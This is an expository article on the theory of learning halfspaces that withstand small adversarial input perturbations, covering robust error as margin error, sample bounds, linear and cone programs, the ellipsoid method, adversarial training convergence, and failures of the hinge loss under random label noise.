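# Learning adversarially robust halfspaces: efficient algorithms and computational hardness

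## What it means for a halfspace to be robust

A halfspace is a classifier that cuts the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary and labels each input by the side it falls on. An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and returns the sign of the total: h(x) = sgn(⟨w, x⟩), where w is the vector of weights and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products. A lender who adds points for income, subtracts points for debt and approves every applicant above a cut-off is using a halfspace. Algorithms for learning good weights from labelled examples go back to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, call this learning problem arguably one of the most influential in the development of machine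 learning.

Since about 2013 researchers have known that trained classifiers can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from inputs they get right. These inputs are called adversarial examples. An attacker can change a classifier's answer by adding unnoticeable noise to a photograph or putting small stickers on a traffic sign (Montasser, 2023, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*). Most work on adversarial examples concerns neural networks, which are hard to prove anything about. Halfspaces are simpler, and under a given set of assumptions one can often prove either that a fast algorithm finds a halfspace that withstands the attacker, or that no fast algorithm does so unless a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is false. Here "fast" means that the running time is polynomial in the dimension d and the other parameters of the problem.

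### Perturbation sets and robust error

Each input x has a label y, either +1 or −1. The adversary can replace x with any input in a perturbation set U(x), which the learner knows in advance, but it does not choose the original x or y. The standard choice is a ball, U(x) = {z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ γ}, where γ is the radius and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The ℓ∞ ball is a common choice for images because it allows every pixel to change by up to γ, which covers alterations too faint to see, as Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) explain in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*.

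The robust error of a classifier h is the probability that the adversary can succeed:

robust error of h = Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ],

where the probability runs over a random example (x, y). Many papers use the name "robust risk" for it. If U(x) contains nothing but x, the formula gives the plain error, the probability that h is wrong on the unperturbed input. Enlarging U(x) can only raise the robust error.

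In this formula the label stays fixed while the input moves. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls this choice "constant-in-the-ball". Suppose the true label of a number is its sign, the input is 0.05 and the radius is 0.1. The adversary can submit −0.05. A classifier that follows the true rule answers −1, which counts as an error because the original example had the label +1. The definition therefore suits problems in which a small change to the input cannot change the true label, such as recognizing a cat in a picture with faint noise.

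"Robust learning" can also mean learning from corrupted training data a classifier that does well on clean test inputs. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting. An adversary may corrupt a fraction η of the training examples, both inputs and labels, and the algorithm still outputs a halfspace whose plain error is at most a fixed power of η, plus a small ε. In the same year, *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) used nearly the same phrase for test-time perturbations. "Noise-tolerant" is a clearer term for the training-data sense and leaves "robust" for the test-time sense. A learner may need both properties if some training labels are wrong and an adversary will also perturb the test inputs.

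### Learning from samples

The learner receives m independent examples from an unknown distribution and must use them to produce a classifier with small robust error on fresh examples. The parameter ε is the excess error we accept, and δ is the probability that the learner fails because its sample is unrepresentative. This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, with robust error in place of plain error.

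The learner's goal depends on what is assumed about the labels. In the realizable case, some halfspace has zero robust error, and the learner must reach robust error at most ε. This is a stronger assumption than the existence of a halfspace that labels every input correctly, because the inputs must also lie some distance from its boundary. In the agnostic case, nothing is assumed about the labels, and the learner must reach robust error at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the smallest robust error that any halfspace achieves. Intermediate models assume that a robust halfspace generates the labels and that some of them are then flipped at random.

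A proper learner must output a halfspace, while an improper learner may output any efficiently computable classifier, such as a majority vote over several halfspaces or the sign of a polynomial. In both cases, the learner's error is compared with that of the best halfspace. A proof that no fast algorithm can output a good halfspace does not by itself rule out a fast improper learner.

The most direct method is robust empirical risk minimization, or robust ERM: find the halfspace that makes the fewest robust errors on the sample,

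minimize over w the number of examples i for which some z in U(xᵢ) has h(z) ≠ yᵢ.

Montasser treats robust ERM as the formal counterpart of adversarial training, a common defence in which engineers train a model on perturbed versions of its training examples.

### Robust error as margin error

Computing robust error requires checking, for each example, whether the classifier mislabels any of infinitely many perturbed inputs. For a halfspace and a norm ball, this check reduces to a single subtraction.

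Write the perturbed input as z = x + u, with ‖u‖ ≤ γ. The classifier is right on z when the score y⟨w, z⟩ is positive. Since the score is linear,

y⟨w, x + u⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, u⟩.

The adversary has no influence on the first term. It wants the second term as negative as possible. Let ‖w‖⋆ be the largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1; this quantity is the dual norm of w. If the budget is γ in place of 1, the largest value is γ‖w‖⋆, and because the ball contains −u whenever it contains u, the most negative value is −γ‖w‖⋆, whatever the label. The lowest score that the adversary can force is therefore

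y⟨w, x⟩ − γ‖w‖⋆.

The loss does not depend on x or on y. A given halfspace pays the same price, γ times its dual norm, on every example. It is right on the whole ball around x exactly when y⟨w, x⟩ is greater than γ‖w‖⋆, or, after dividing,

y⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖⋆ > γ.

The left-hand side is the example's margin, which is the distance from x to the boundary in the adversary's norm, with a minus sign if x is on the wrong side. Multiplying w by ten multiplies both the score and the dual norm by ten, so the margin doesn't depend on the scale of w.

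For an ℓp ball, the dual norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The best ℓ2 perturbation of size γ moves x along w towards the boundary and changes ⟨w, x⟩ by γ times the ℓ2 norm of w. The best ℓ∞ perturbation shifts every coordinate by γ in the harmful direction, which changes ⟨w, x⟩ by γ times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 adversary does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

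For w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0.5) with label +1, the score is 3·1 + 4·0.5 = 5. For each norm, the table gives the distance from x to the boundary and the most damaging input within radius 0.8.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Worst input at radius 0.8 | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (0.52, −0.14) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (0.2, −0.3) | −0.6 |
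| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (1, −0.3) | 1.8 |

At radius 0.8, an ℓ∞ adversary can push the point across the boundary but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary cannot, even though the classifier and the input are the same in every row. The gap between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is modest in two dimensions, but it can grow with the number of coordinates. If a halfspace weights all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image equally, the ℓ1 norm of its weight vector is 28 times the ℓ2 norm, so each image is 28 times closer to the boundary in ℓ∞ distance than in ℓ2 distance.

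Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, proved the distance formula more generally, for allowed changes that form any closed convex set symmetric about the origin. It also holds for halfspaces with a threshold, sgn(⟨w, x⟩ − b), because the adversary cannot change b. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that, for every distribution, the robust error of a halfspace at radius γ equals its margin error at γ, the probability that the margin falls short of γ. The two papers differ on examples whose worst score is exactly zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues set sgn(0) = +1, so such an example counts as correct if its label is +1 and as an error otherwise, and their definition of margin error follows the same rule. Cullina and colleagues count every point on the boundary as wrong. The choice matters only if inputs lie at distance exactly γ with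 positive probability.

Because of this identity, robust learning of halfspaces is the same problem as agnostic learning of halfspaces with a margin. Researchers studied that problem long before they discussed adversarial examples, and its algorithms and hardness proofs carry over without change.

### Robust error and boundary volume

A halfspace can classify every example correctly and still have no robustness. Suppose every example has the form x = (0.01y, 0.5y), where y = ±1 is the label. The weight vector (1, 0) classifies every example correctly, but every input lies only 0.01 from its boundary, so its robust error at ℓ2 radius 0.1 is 1. The weight vector (0, 1) also classifies every example correctly, but every input lies 0.5 from its boundary, so its robust error at the same radius is 0. A learning algorithm that only minimizes ordinary error does not favor the second over the first.

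To separate the two ways in which a classifier can fail, Lange and Vasilyan use the boundary volume: the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. The label y plays no part in it. They point out that

robust error ≤ plain error + boundary volume,

and the reason takes two lines. Suppose the adversary succeeds on (x, y), so that some z within distance r of x has h(z) ≠ y. Either h was already wrong on x, which is a plain error, or h(x) = y, in which case h(z) differs from h(x) and x belongs to the boundary volume. The argument uses nothing about halfspaces, so the inequality holds for classifiers of any shape, and Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, rely on it for curved boundaries.

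The inequality is also tight to within a factor of two. The adversary can always leave x where it is, so the robust error is at least the plain error. It is also at least the boundary volume. If x lies within r of a point z that h labels differently, then h gives one of the two points a label other than x's true label, because there are only two labels, and the adversary can submit that point. The sum on the right is therefore at most twice the robust error, and a learner that keeps both terms small has solved the robust problem up to that factor.

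The boundary volume of a halfspace depends on the data. In the example with the weights (1, 0) it is 1. For inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution it is small for every halfspace. The ℓ2 distance from a Gaussian input to a boundary through the origin is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, in any dimension, so it is at most r with probability below 0.8r. At r = 0.1 about 8 per cent of inputs are vulnerable. More generally, Lange and Vasilyan state that the boundary volume is proportional to r for log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm) with light tails and the same variance in every direction. On such data any halfspace with small plain error also has small robust error for small r. This guarantee does not extend to improper learners, since the boundary of their output need not be flat.

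The adversary's radius is on a different scale in results for arbitrary data than in results for Gaussian data. Theorems for arbitrary data usually assume the inputs lie in the unit ball, and write the radius as γ. A standard Gaussian input in d dimensions has length about √d, and the radius is written r. Rescaling Gaussian data to fit in the unit ball gives γ ≈ r/√d, so r = 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions corresponds to γ = 0.001.

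### How many examples the learner needs

Learning a halfspace robustly takes no more data than learning one in the standard setting, at least in the worst case over distributions, even though the learner must classify every point in a ball around each example correctly.

In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. For halfspaces with a threshold in d dimensions, it is d + 1. Cullina and colleagues studied the largest number of labelled examples on which halfspaces can produce every possible pattern of robust successes and failures. They proved that this number is also d + 1 for every ℓp ball, which answered a question Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had raised the same year.

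Their argument rests on the margin formula. Scale every halfspace so that its dual norm is 1. The margin of example i is then mᵢ = yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − b), which is linear in the d + 1 numbers that make up w and b. Given n examples, the possible lists of margins (m₁, …, mₙ) therefore all lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If n is d + 2 or more, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to that subspace, and one can choose its sign so that its entries have a sum of at least zero. For every halfspace this gives

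Σ vᵢ(mᵢ − γ) = −γ Σ vᵢ ≤ 0.

Suppose some halfspace were robustly correct on exactly the examples where vᵢ is positive. Then mᵢ − γ would be positive on those examples, and both vᵢ and mᵢ − γ would be zero or negative on the others. Every term of the sum would be at least zero and at least one would be positive, which contradicts the inequality. So no halfspace produces this pattern, and halfspaces cannot produce every pattern on d + 2 examples.

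From here the usual theory takes over. As Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, record, a sample of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the robust error on the sample is within ε of the true robust error for all halfspaces at the same time. The halfspace with the fewest robust errors on the sample is then within 2ε of the best one. With d = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the expression comes to about 42,000 examples, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. It is the same expression as for ordinary agnostic learning, and neither the radius nor the norm occurs in it.

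Robust learning can be harder for other classes of classifiers. Cullina and colleagues constructed a class with VC dimension 1 whose robust counterpart has arbitrarily large VC dimension, and in 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples. Robust ERM can fail for such classes, and until recently the known improper learners needed, in the worst case, a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, made the dependence linear by running robust ERM on many random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote. With a related voting scheme, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the bound (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, where d is now the VC dimension, for every class and every choice of perturbation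 sets. Halfspaces under a norm ball do not need these voting schemes. However, Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound also covers halfspaces whose perturbation sets are irregular and vary from input to input, which the margin argument does not.

All these bounds are worst-case, and on a particular distribution robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues found that it does, by a factor of order √d, for a mixture of two Gaussians under ℓ∞ perturbations. This is consistent with the two tasks having the same worst-case bound, because on an easy distribution ordinary learning may need far fewer examples than the bound, and robust learning may not see the same reduction.

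Checking one halfspace takes little computation. It requires computing the dual norm of w once, taking one inner product per example, and counting the margins that fall short of γ. Finding the halfspace with the fewest robust errors is much harder. The number of errors is a step function of w, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show which direction to search in. One could instead list every pattern of robust errors that halfspaces can produce on the sample and pick the best. By a standard consequence of the VC dimension, m examples admit at most (em/(d + 1))^(d + 1) patterns, where e ≈ 2.718. For the 42,000 examples in 100 dimensions, this bound is about 10³⁰⁸. In the agnostic case, where labels may be arbitrarily wrong, the exact problem is intractable in general. When some halfspace is robustly correct on every example, the problem has much more structure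 to exploit, because each example rules out a whole region of weight vectors instead of only adding one to a count.

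## Correct labels: finding a robust halfspace in polynomial time

When some halfspace is robustly correct on every training example, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one. If the perturbation sets are norm balls, an off-the-shelf solver for linear or cone programs can do this. For more general perturbation sets, an algorithm can search through weight vectors, using each successful attack to rule out some of them.

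### Linear and cone programs

By the margin formula, w is robustly correct on example i when yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is greater than γ‖w‖⋆. The scale of w is free, so the learner can ask for a gap of at least 1 between the two quantities:

yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − γ‖w‖⋆ ≥ 1 for every example i.

Every halfspace that is robustly correct on the sample satisfies these m inequalities once w is long enough. The inequalities are also convex, meaning the average of two solutions is again a solution, and solvers rely on this property.

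Under ℓ∞ perturbations ‖w‖⋆ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is not linear in w, but one extra variable per coordinate removes the difficulty. Find w and s such that

yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − γ(s₁ + … + s_d) ≥ 1 for every example i,

−sⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ sⱼ for every coordinate j.

Each sⱼ is at least |wⱼ|, so every solution has at least the margin that robustness requires. Setting sⱼ = |wⱼ| shows that the constraints exclude no robust halfspace. The linear program has 2d variables and m + 2d inequalities. For 42,000 examples in 100 dimensions, it has 200 variables and 42,200 inequalities, which is routine for a modern solver.

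Under ℓ2 perturbations, the inequality becomes yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − 1 ≥ γ‖w‖₂. This is a second-order cone constraint, meaning that a linear expression must be at least as large as the length of a vector. Polynomial-time algorithms solve second-order cone programs to any desired accuracy.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) proved the ℓ∞ result as part of a more general one. Its program gives each example a variable rᵢ that must be at least the largest drop in score the adversary can cause, and requires the unperturbed score to exceed rᵢ. For a halfspace, the largest drop is γ‖w‖₁, and the program reduces to the linear one above. The paper concluded that a polynomial-time learner can match the radius of the best halfspace, which it could not guarantee for degree-2 boundaries.

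A learner that does not know γ in advance can minimize ‖w‖⋆ subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every i. The solution has the largest minimum margin of any halfspace on the sample, 1/‖w‖⋆. For ℓ2 this is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard method that long predates the study of adversarial examples.

The choice of norm matters even with two examples in the plane. Suppose (4, 1) is labeled + and (−4, −3) is labeled −, and the halfspace's boundary must pass through the origin. The table gives the smaller of the two margins for two choices of w.

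| Weight vector | Smallest ℓ2 margin | Smallest ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 17/√17 ≈ 4.12 | 17/5 = 3.4 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |

The ℓ2 program returns (4, 1) and the ℓ∞ program returns (1, 0). Suppose the adversary may change each coordinate by up to 3.5. It can move the first example to (0.5, −2.5), where w = (4, 1) gives a score of 4·0.5 − 2.5 = −0.5 and therefore the wrong label. At the same point, w = (1, 0) gives a score of 0.5, and no other allowed move lowers that score further. A learner that maximizes the ℓ2 margin can therefore miss a halfspace that is perfectly robust under ℓ∞ perturbations.

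Ordinary training has this problem. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin. On these two examples, its direction would approach (4, 1), and the classifier would still be vulnerable at radius 3.5 however long training ran.

### Perturbation sets that are not balls

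If an adversary can rotate an image, shift it, or choose between several kinds of change, U(x) is not a ball in any norm. Montasser and colleagues gave a general condition under which a learner can still find a robust halfspace in polynomial time.

They began by replacing U(x) with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its points. This doesn't change which halfspaces are robust. A halfspace that gives every point of U(x) a positive score also gives every average of those points a positive score. Since the hull contains U(x), a halfspace that fails somewhere on U(x) also fails on the hull. They can therefore treat a perturbation set with holes or separate pieces as if it were convex.

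Some perturbation sets U(x) are small enough to list. If an adversary can rotate each image by a whole number of degrees between −30 and 30, every image has 61 versions, and 1,000 images give a linear program with 61,000 constraints. For larger or infinite sets, Montasser and colleagues assume access to a separation oracle, a procedure that takes x and a point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a flat boundary with z on one side and all of U(x) on the other. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius γ, the procedure only has to find a coordinate in which z differs from x by more than γ and place the boundary perpendicular to that axis.

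The next step is to turn the separation oracle for U(x) into a robustness checker, which takes a halfspace w and an example (x, y) and either confirms that w is correct on all of U(x) or returns a perturbation on which it fails. The failing perturbations are the points z in U(x) with y⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0, and they form a convex set because they are the intersection of U(x) and a halfspace. The oracle separates any point outside U(x) from this set, and the hyperplane ⟨w, z⟩ = 0 separates any point with y⟨w, z⟩ > 0. A search for a point in the set therefore either finds a failing perturbation or shows that there is none.

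The search procedure is the ellipsoid method, which the learner uses again to find w. The method maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of weight vectors, that contains the solutions.

1. Take w to be the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. Run the robustness checker on w and every training example. If w passes on all of them, output w.
3. Otherwise, the checker has returned a perturbation z of some xᵢ with yᵢ⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0. Every robust halfspace w′ has yᵢ⟨w′, z⟩ > 0, so discard all weight vectors that do not.
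4. Enclose what is left in a smaller ellipsoid and start again.

In the worked example at radius 3.5, the candidate (4, 1) fails at (0.5, −2.5). Every robust w must satisfy 0.5w₁ − 2.5w₂ > 0, so w₂ < w₁/5. If the next candidate were (4, −1), it would fail on the other example, which the adversary can move to (−0.5, −6.5). This gives the cut w₂ > −w₁/13. Every weight vector that satisfies both cuts is robust on both examples, so these two cuts describe the solutions completely. In higher dimensions the learner may need many more cuts.

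Montasser and colleagues bound the number of rounds by O(d²b), where b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions, the examples and the perturbations. Each round shrinks the ellipsoid's volume only by a factor of about 1 − 1/(2d), so it takes about 2d rounds to divide the volume by 2.7. The starting ellipsoid can be larger than the region of solutions by a factor exponential in db, because each of the d coordinates may need b bits of precision. The learner may therefore need on the order of db such divisions, which gives the d²b bound. In each round, the learner runs the checker on up to m examples. For a norm ball the checker is the margin formula, but for other sets it may be a second ellipsoid search nested inside the main one.

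The dependence on b, which makes a problem with long numbers take more rounds than the same problem with short ones, also occurs in ordinary learning. If U(x) contains only x, finding a robust halfspace means solving a system of linear inequalities, and in 2020 no one knew an algorithm that does this in a number of arithmetic steps independent of the size of the numbers. Montasser and colleagues point out that removing b from their running time would require such an algorithm.

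The learned halfspace must also have low robust error on new data. If the perturbations form a symmetric convex set around each input, the agnostic sample bound still applies. But because the learner now makes no robust errors on the sample, the standard theory for the realizable case allows a smaller sample, of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. With d = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 6,100 examples instead of 42,000, up to constant factors.

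### When evaluating robustness is already hard

Montasser and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient. The separation oracle is sufficient for learning, but they proved it necessary for a different task, evaluating the robust loss, which means deciding whether a given halfspace, with any threshold, withstands every perturbation of a given example.

Suppose we have a fast evaluator, and fix an input x. Given a point z, we want either to confirm that z is in U(x) or to find a hyperplane that separates them. The halfspaces that label all of U(x) positive form a convex set K. We can use the evaluator to test whether a halfspace is in K, because the halfspaces in K are those with zero robust loss on the example (x, +1). Yin Tat Lee, Aaron Sidford and Santosh Vempala showed in 2018 how to turn such membership tests into approximate cutting planes for K. With those cuts,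 the ellipsoid method searches K for a halfspace that labels z negative. If it finds one, that halfspace separates z from U(x), up to a small tolerance. If it finds none, z must lie within the tolerance of U(x). This gives an approximate separation oracle for U(x) that runs in polynomial time.

This does not prove that a learner needs a separation oracle, because a learner only has to output one good halfspace, not evaluate every halfspace. If all the data are at a single point, a constant classifier is robust however complicated the perturbation set is, as Awasthi and colleagues remark in another context. A learner could also replace U(x) with a larger, simpler set, such as a box around it, and succeed whenever the data remain separable under the larger set. The theorem does rule out a general method that checks arbitrary candidate halfspaces against a set for which efficient separation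 is impossible.

Such sets arise from simple perturbations. Suppose an input consists of k numbers and the halfspace acts only on their pairwise products zᵢzⱼ. The numbers all start at zero, and the adversary may move each one anywhere between −1 and 1. The perturbation set then consists of every list of products the adversary can produce. A halfspace with weights aᵢⱼ and threshold t classifies a negative example robustly only if the maximum of Σ aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over these moves is below t.

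Finding that largest value is NP-hard, because it would give the size of the largest cut in a graph. Take a graph with k vertices, and set aᵢⱼ = −1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge and 0 for every other pair. The sum is linear in each zᵢ when the others are fixed, so the adversary can reach the largest value with every zᵢ equal to −1 or 1, which splits the vertices into two groups. An edge adds 1 to the sum if it joins the two groups and subtracts 1 if it stays within a group. The largest value is therefore twice the number of edges in the largest cut, minus the total number of edges. For a triangle, the largest cut has two edges, so the value is 2·2 − 3 = 1. Unless P = NP, there is therefore no fast evaluator for this perturbation set and no fast exact separation oracle for its hull.

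Awasthi and colleagues cite a proof that, with general weights, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the largest value within a factor (log k)ᶜ, for some constant c > 0, unless every problem in NP can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. The original ℓ∞ ball is as easy to handle as a perturbation set can be, and the difficulty comes entirely from the products.

### Adversarial training on separable data

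Engineers rarely solve these programs. They use adversarial training, which alternates between attacking the current model and updating it on the attacked examples. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, asked how many rounds this takes to produce a robust halfspace under ℓ2 perturbations. They assumed that the inputs lie in the unit ball and that some halfspace has ℓ2 margin at least M on every example, where M is larger than the perturbation radius γ.

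Their simplest algorithm is a robust version of the Perceptron. It starts at w = 0 and draws examples at random. If the current halfspace has margin greater than γ on the example, it does nothing. Otherwise it perturbs x against the current w and adds the result, times its label:

w ← w + yx − γ w/‖w‖.

(The last term is zero while w is zero.) Let w⋆ be a unit vector with margin M on every example. Each update raises ⟨w, w⋆⟩ by at least M − γ, because yx contributes at least M and the perturbation takes away at most γ. Each update also raises ‖w‖² by at most (1 + γ)², because the algorithm updates only when the example's worst-case score is zero or negative. After T updates,

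T(M − γ) ≤ ⟨w, w⋆⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √T (1 + γ),

and so T is at most ((1 + γ)/(M − γ))². When the updates stop, the margin is at least γ on every example. The bound contains neither the dimension nor the number of examples.

The bound for the ellipsoid method depends only on the logarithm of the same ratio. A ball of radius (M − γ)/(1 + γ) around w⋆ contains only robust halfspaces, so a search that starts from a ball of radius 2 ends after at most about 2d(d + 1) ln(2(1 + γ)/(M − γ)) rounds. The table compares the two bounds for d = 100 and γ = 0.1.

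| Gap M − γ | Robust Perceptron, updates | Ellipsoid method, rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 62,000 |
| 0.01 | 12,100 | 109,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1.2 trillion | 295,000 |

The Perceptron is much faster than the ellipsoid method when the best halfspace's margin is well above the adversary's radius, but the ellipsoid method is faster when that radius is very close to the largest that any halfspace can withstand.

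Charles and colleagues proved similar bounds for adversarial training with logistic regression, where the learner minimizes the average of ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + γ‖w‖)) over the sample. The gradient of the ordinary loss at the perturbed examples, with the perturbations held fixed, is a descent direction for this robust loss, so alternately perturbing the examples and updating w amounts to gradient descent on it. The robust loss after t rounds is of order (ln t)²/t. Once it falls below (ln 2)/n, where n is the number of examples, every example has loss below ln 2 and therefore margin at least γ. This takes a number of rounds polynomial in n and 1/(M − γ), and a version that uses one random example per round has a similar bound.

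The choice of update rule is essential. Charles and colleagues also considered a learner that keeps every adversarial example it has ever seen and, in each round, may choose any halfspace that labels the original data and all the stored examples correctly. It can take exponentially long to become robust. Their data set has two points, Mv with label + and −Mv with label −, for a unit vector v in d dimensions. For any ε up to γ, there is a sequence of permitted choices whose margin stays at or below ε for at least

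½ exp( c(d − 1)ε²/(M + ε)² )

rounds, where c is a constant.

In this construction, every chosen w is almost perpendicular to v, with just enough of a component along v to label the data correctly. An attack on one such halfspace pushes the data along that halfspace's own direction, which barely affects a halfspace pointing elsewhere. High-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the learner can keep choosing new ones. The ellipsoid method collects the same kind of constraint from each failure but always tries the centre of the remaining region, so each failure removes a fixed fraction of that region. The exponential bound applies to the worst permitted choice, and a learner that picked the largest-margin halfspace each time would be robust from the first round on these data.

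Gradient descent without adversarial examples is also slow, because its margin approaches the largest ℓ2 margin with a gap that shrinks only like 1/log t, as *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* notes. Bringing the gap below M − γ can therefore take a number of rounds exponential in 1/(M − γ). In an example from Charles and colleagues, the only data point is (1, 0) with label +, and the starting weights are (0, c). After t steps of size 1, the first weight is at most ln(t + 1), while the second stays at c. Reaching margin γ takes at least exp(γc/√(1 − γ²)) − 1 steps, which is about 30,000 for γ = 0.9 and c = 5. (Their theorem has the larger exponent c/(1 − γ), but the last step of the proof does not support it.) The delay depends on the bad starting point, since from w = 0 the first step gives the best direction.

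Their experiments used two small data sets, one made of two discs of points in the plane and the other of two species from the Iris flower data. Adversarial training quickly reached margin γ on both and then improved slowly, while ordinary gradient descent took much longer to reach the same margin.

These results are for ℓ2 perturbations. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed gradient descent on the robust logistic loss under ℓ∞ perturbations, where ‖w‖₁ replaces ‖w‖₂. They proved that with any constant step size, the direction of w converges to the unit vector that maximizes the smallest value of yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − γ‖w‖₁ over the sample. This vector has zero robust error on the sample whenever some halfspace does. Earlier work needed step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

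In the two-point example, the limit depends on the training radius γ. It is the direction of (4 − γ, 1 − γ) for γ up to 1, and (1, 0) for γ from 1 to 4. Training at radius 0.5 leads to (3.5, 0.5), whose ℓ∞ margin is 3.625, while training at any radius between 1 and 4 gives the best possible margin of 4. The distance to the limit shrinks slowly, like (ln ln t)/ln t, and Feng and Paudice give a two-point data set on which it shrinks no faster.

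They also showed that no bound on the number of rounds can depend on the margin alone, as the ℓ2 bounds do for a fixed number of examples. For any γ below 2 and any number of rounds T above 64/γ, they constructed a single example on which the robust loss is still above a fixed constant after T rounds, whatever the step size. The example has first coordinate 2 and 16T⁴ other coordinates, each equal to 1/(4T²). Its length is always √5, and the halfspace with weight only on the first coordinate has margin 2 on it, which exceeds the radius by 2 − γ. The small coordinates are each below the radius, so they don't help against the adversary. But gradient descent keeps pushing their weights back and forth across zero, and these small errors add up in the penalty γ‖w‖₁.

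The construction forces about d^(1/4)/2 rounds in d dimensions, which is compatible with a polynomial running time. Forcing T = 100 rounds, for example, requires about 1.6 billion dimensions. The linear program avoids this difficulty because its solution puts no weight on the small coordinates.

All of these algorithms need a sample in which some halfspace robustly classifies every point. If the worked example also contained a copy of (4, 1) with the label −, the linear program would have no solution and the robust Perceptron would never stop updating.

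## Labels flipped at random

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced random classification noise in 1987. In the robust version of their model, some halfspace w⋆ is robustly correct on every input before each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. When a label flips, w⋆ is wrong even on the unperturbed input, so its robust error is exactly η. No classifier can do better, because the flips don't depend on the input. The goal is therefore robust error at most η + ε.

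### How flips mislead the standard methods

At η = 0.2, the chance that 100 examples all keep their true labels is about two in ten billion. If two inputs less than 2γ apart have opposite labels, their perturbation balls overlap and no halfspace is robustly correct on both, so the linear program has no solution. Finding the smallest set of examples whose removal makes the program solvable is robust ERM, which is NP-hard when labels may be arbitrarily wrong.

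A common alternative is to penalize constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Let s = y⟨w, x⟩ be the score of an example. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s/γ), is zero when the score is at least γ and increases linearly as the score falls below γ. It is convex, and on clean data a halfspace with margin γ has zero loss.

When labels are flipped at random, its minimizer can be badly wrong. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) describes a data set of four inputs, all with true label +: (1, 0), (γ, 5γ), and two copies of (γ, −γ). Take γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2. The halfspace w = (1, 0) labels every input correctly and is robust at every ℓ2 radius below 0.1. The table gives mean losses over the noisy labels, and the next subsection defines the two-slope loss.

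| Weight vector | True labels it gets right | Mean hinge loss | Mean two-slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | all | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| (0.1, 0.18) | half | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The hinge loss has its minimum at (0.1, 0.18), which mislabels both copies of (0.1, −0.1). The flipped labels at (1, 0) cause this error. The good halfspace gives that input a score of 1, so each flipped label there has a hinge loss of 1 + 1/0.1 = 11. Shrinking w reduces this loss, but the other inputs then lose their margins. The minimizer restores the margin of (0.1, 0.5) by tilting w towards it, which puts (0.1, −0.1) on the wrong side.

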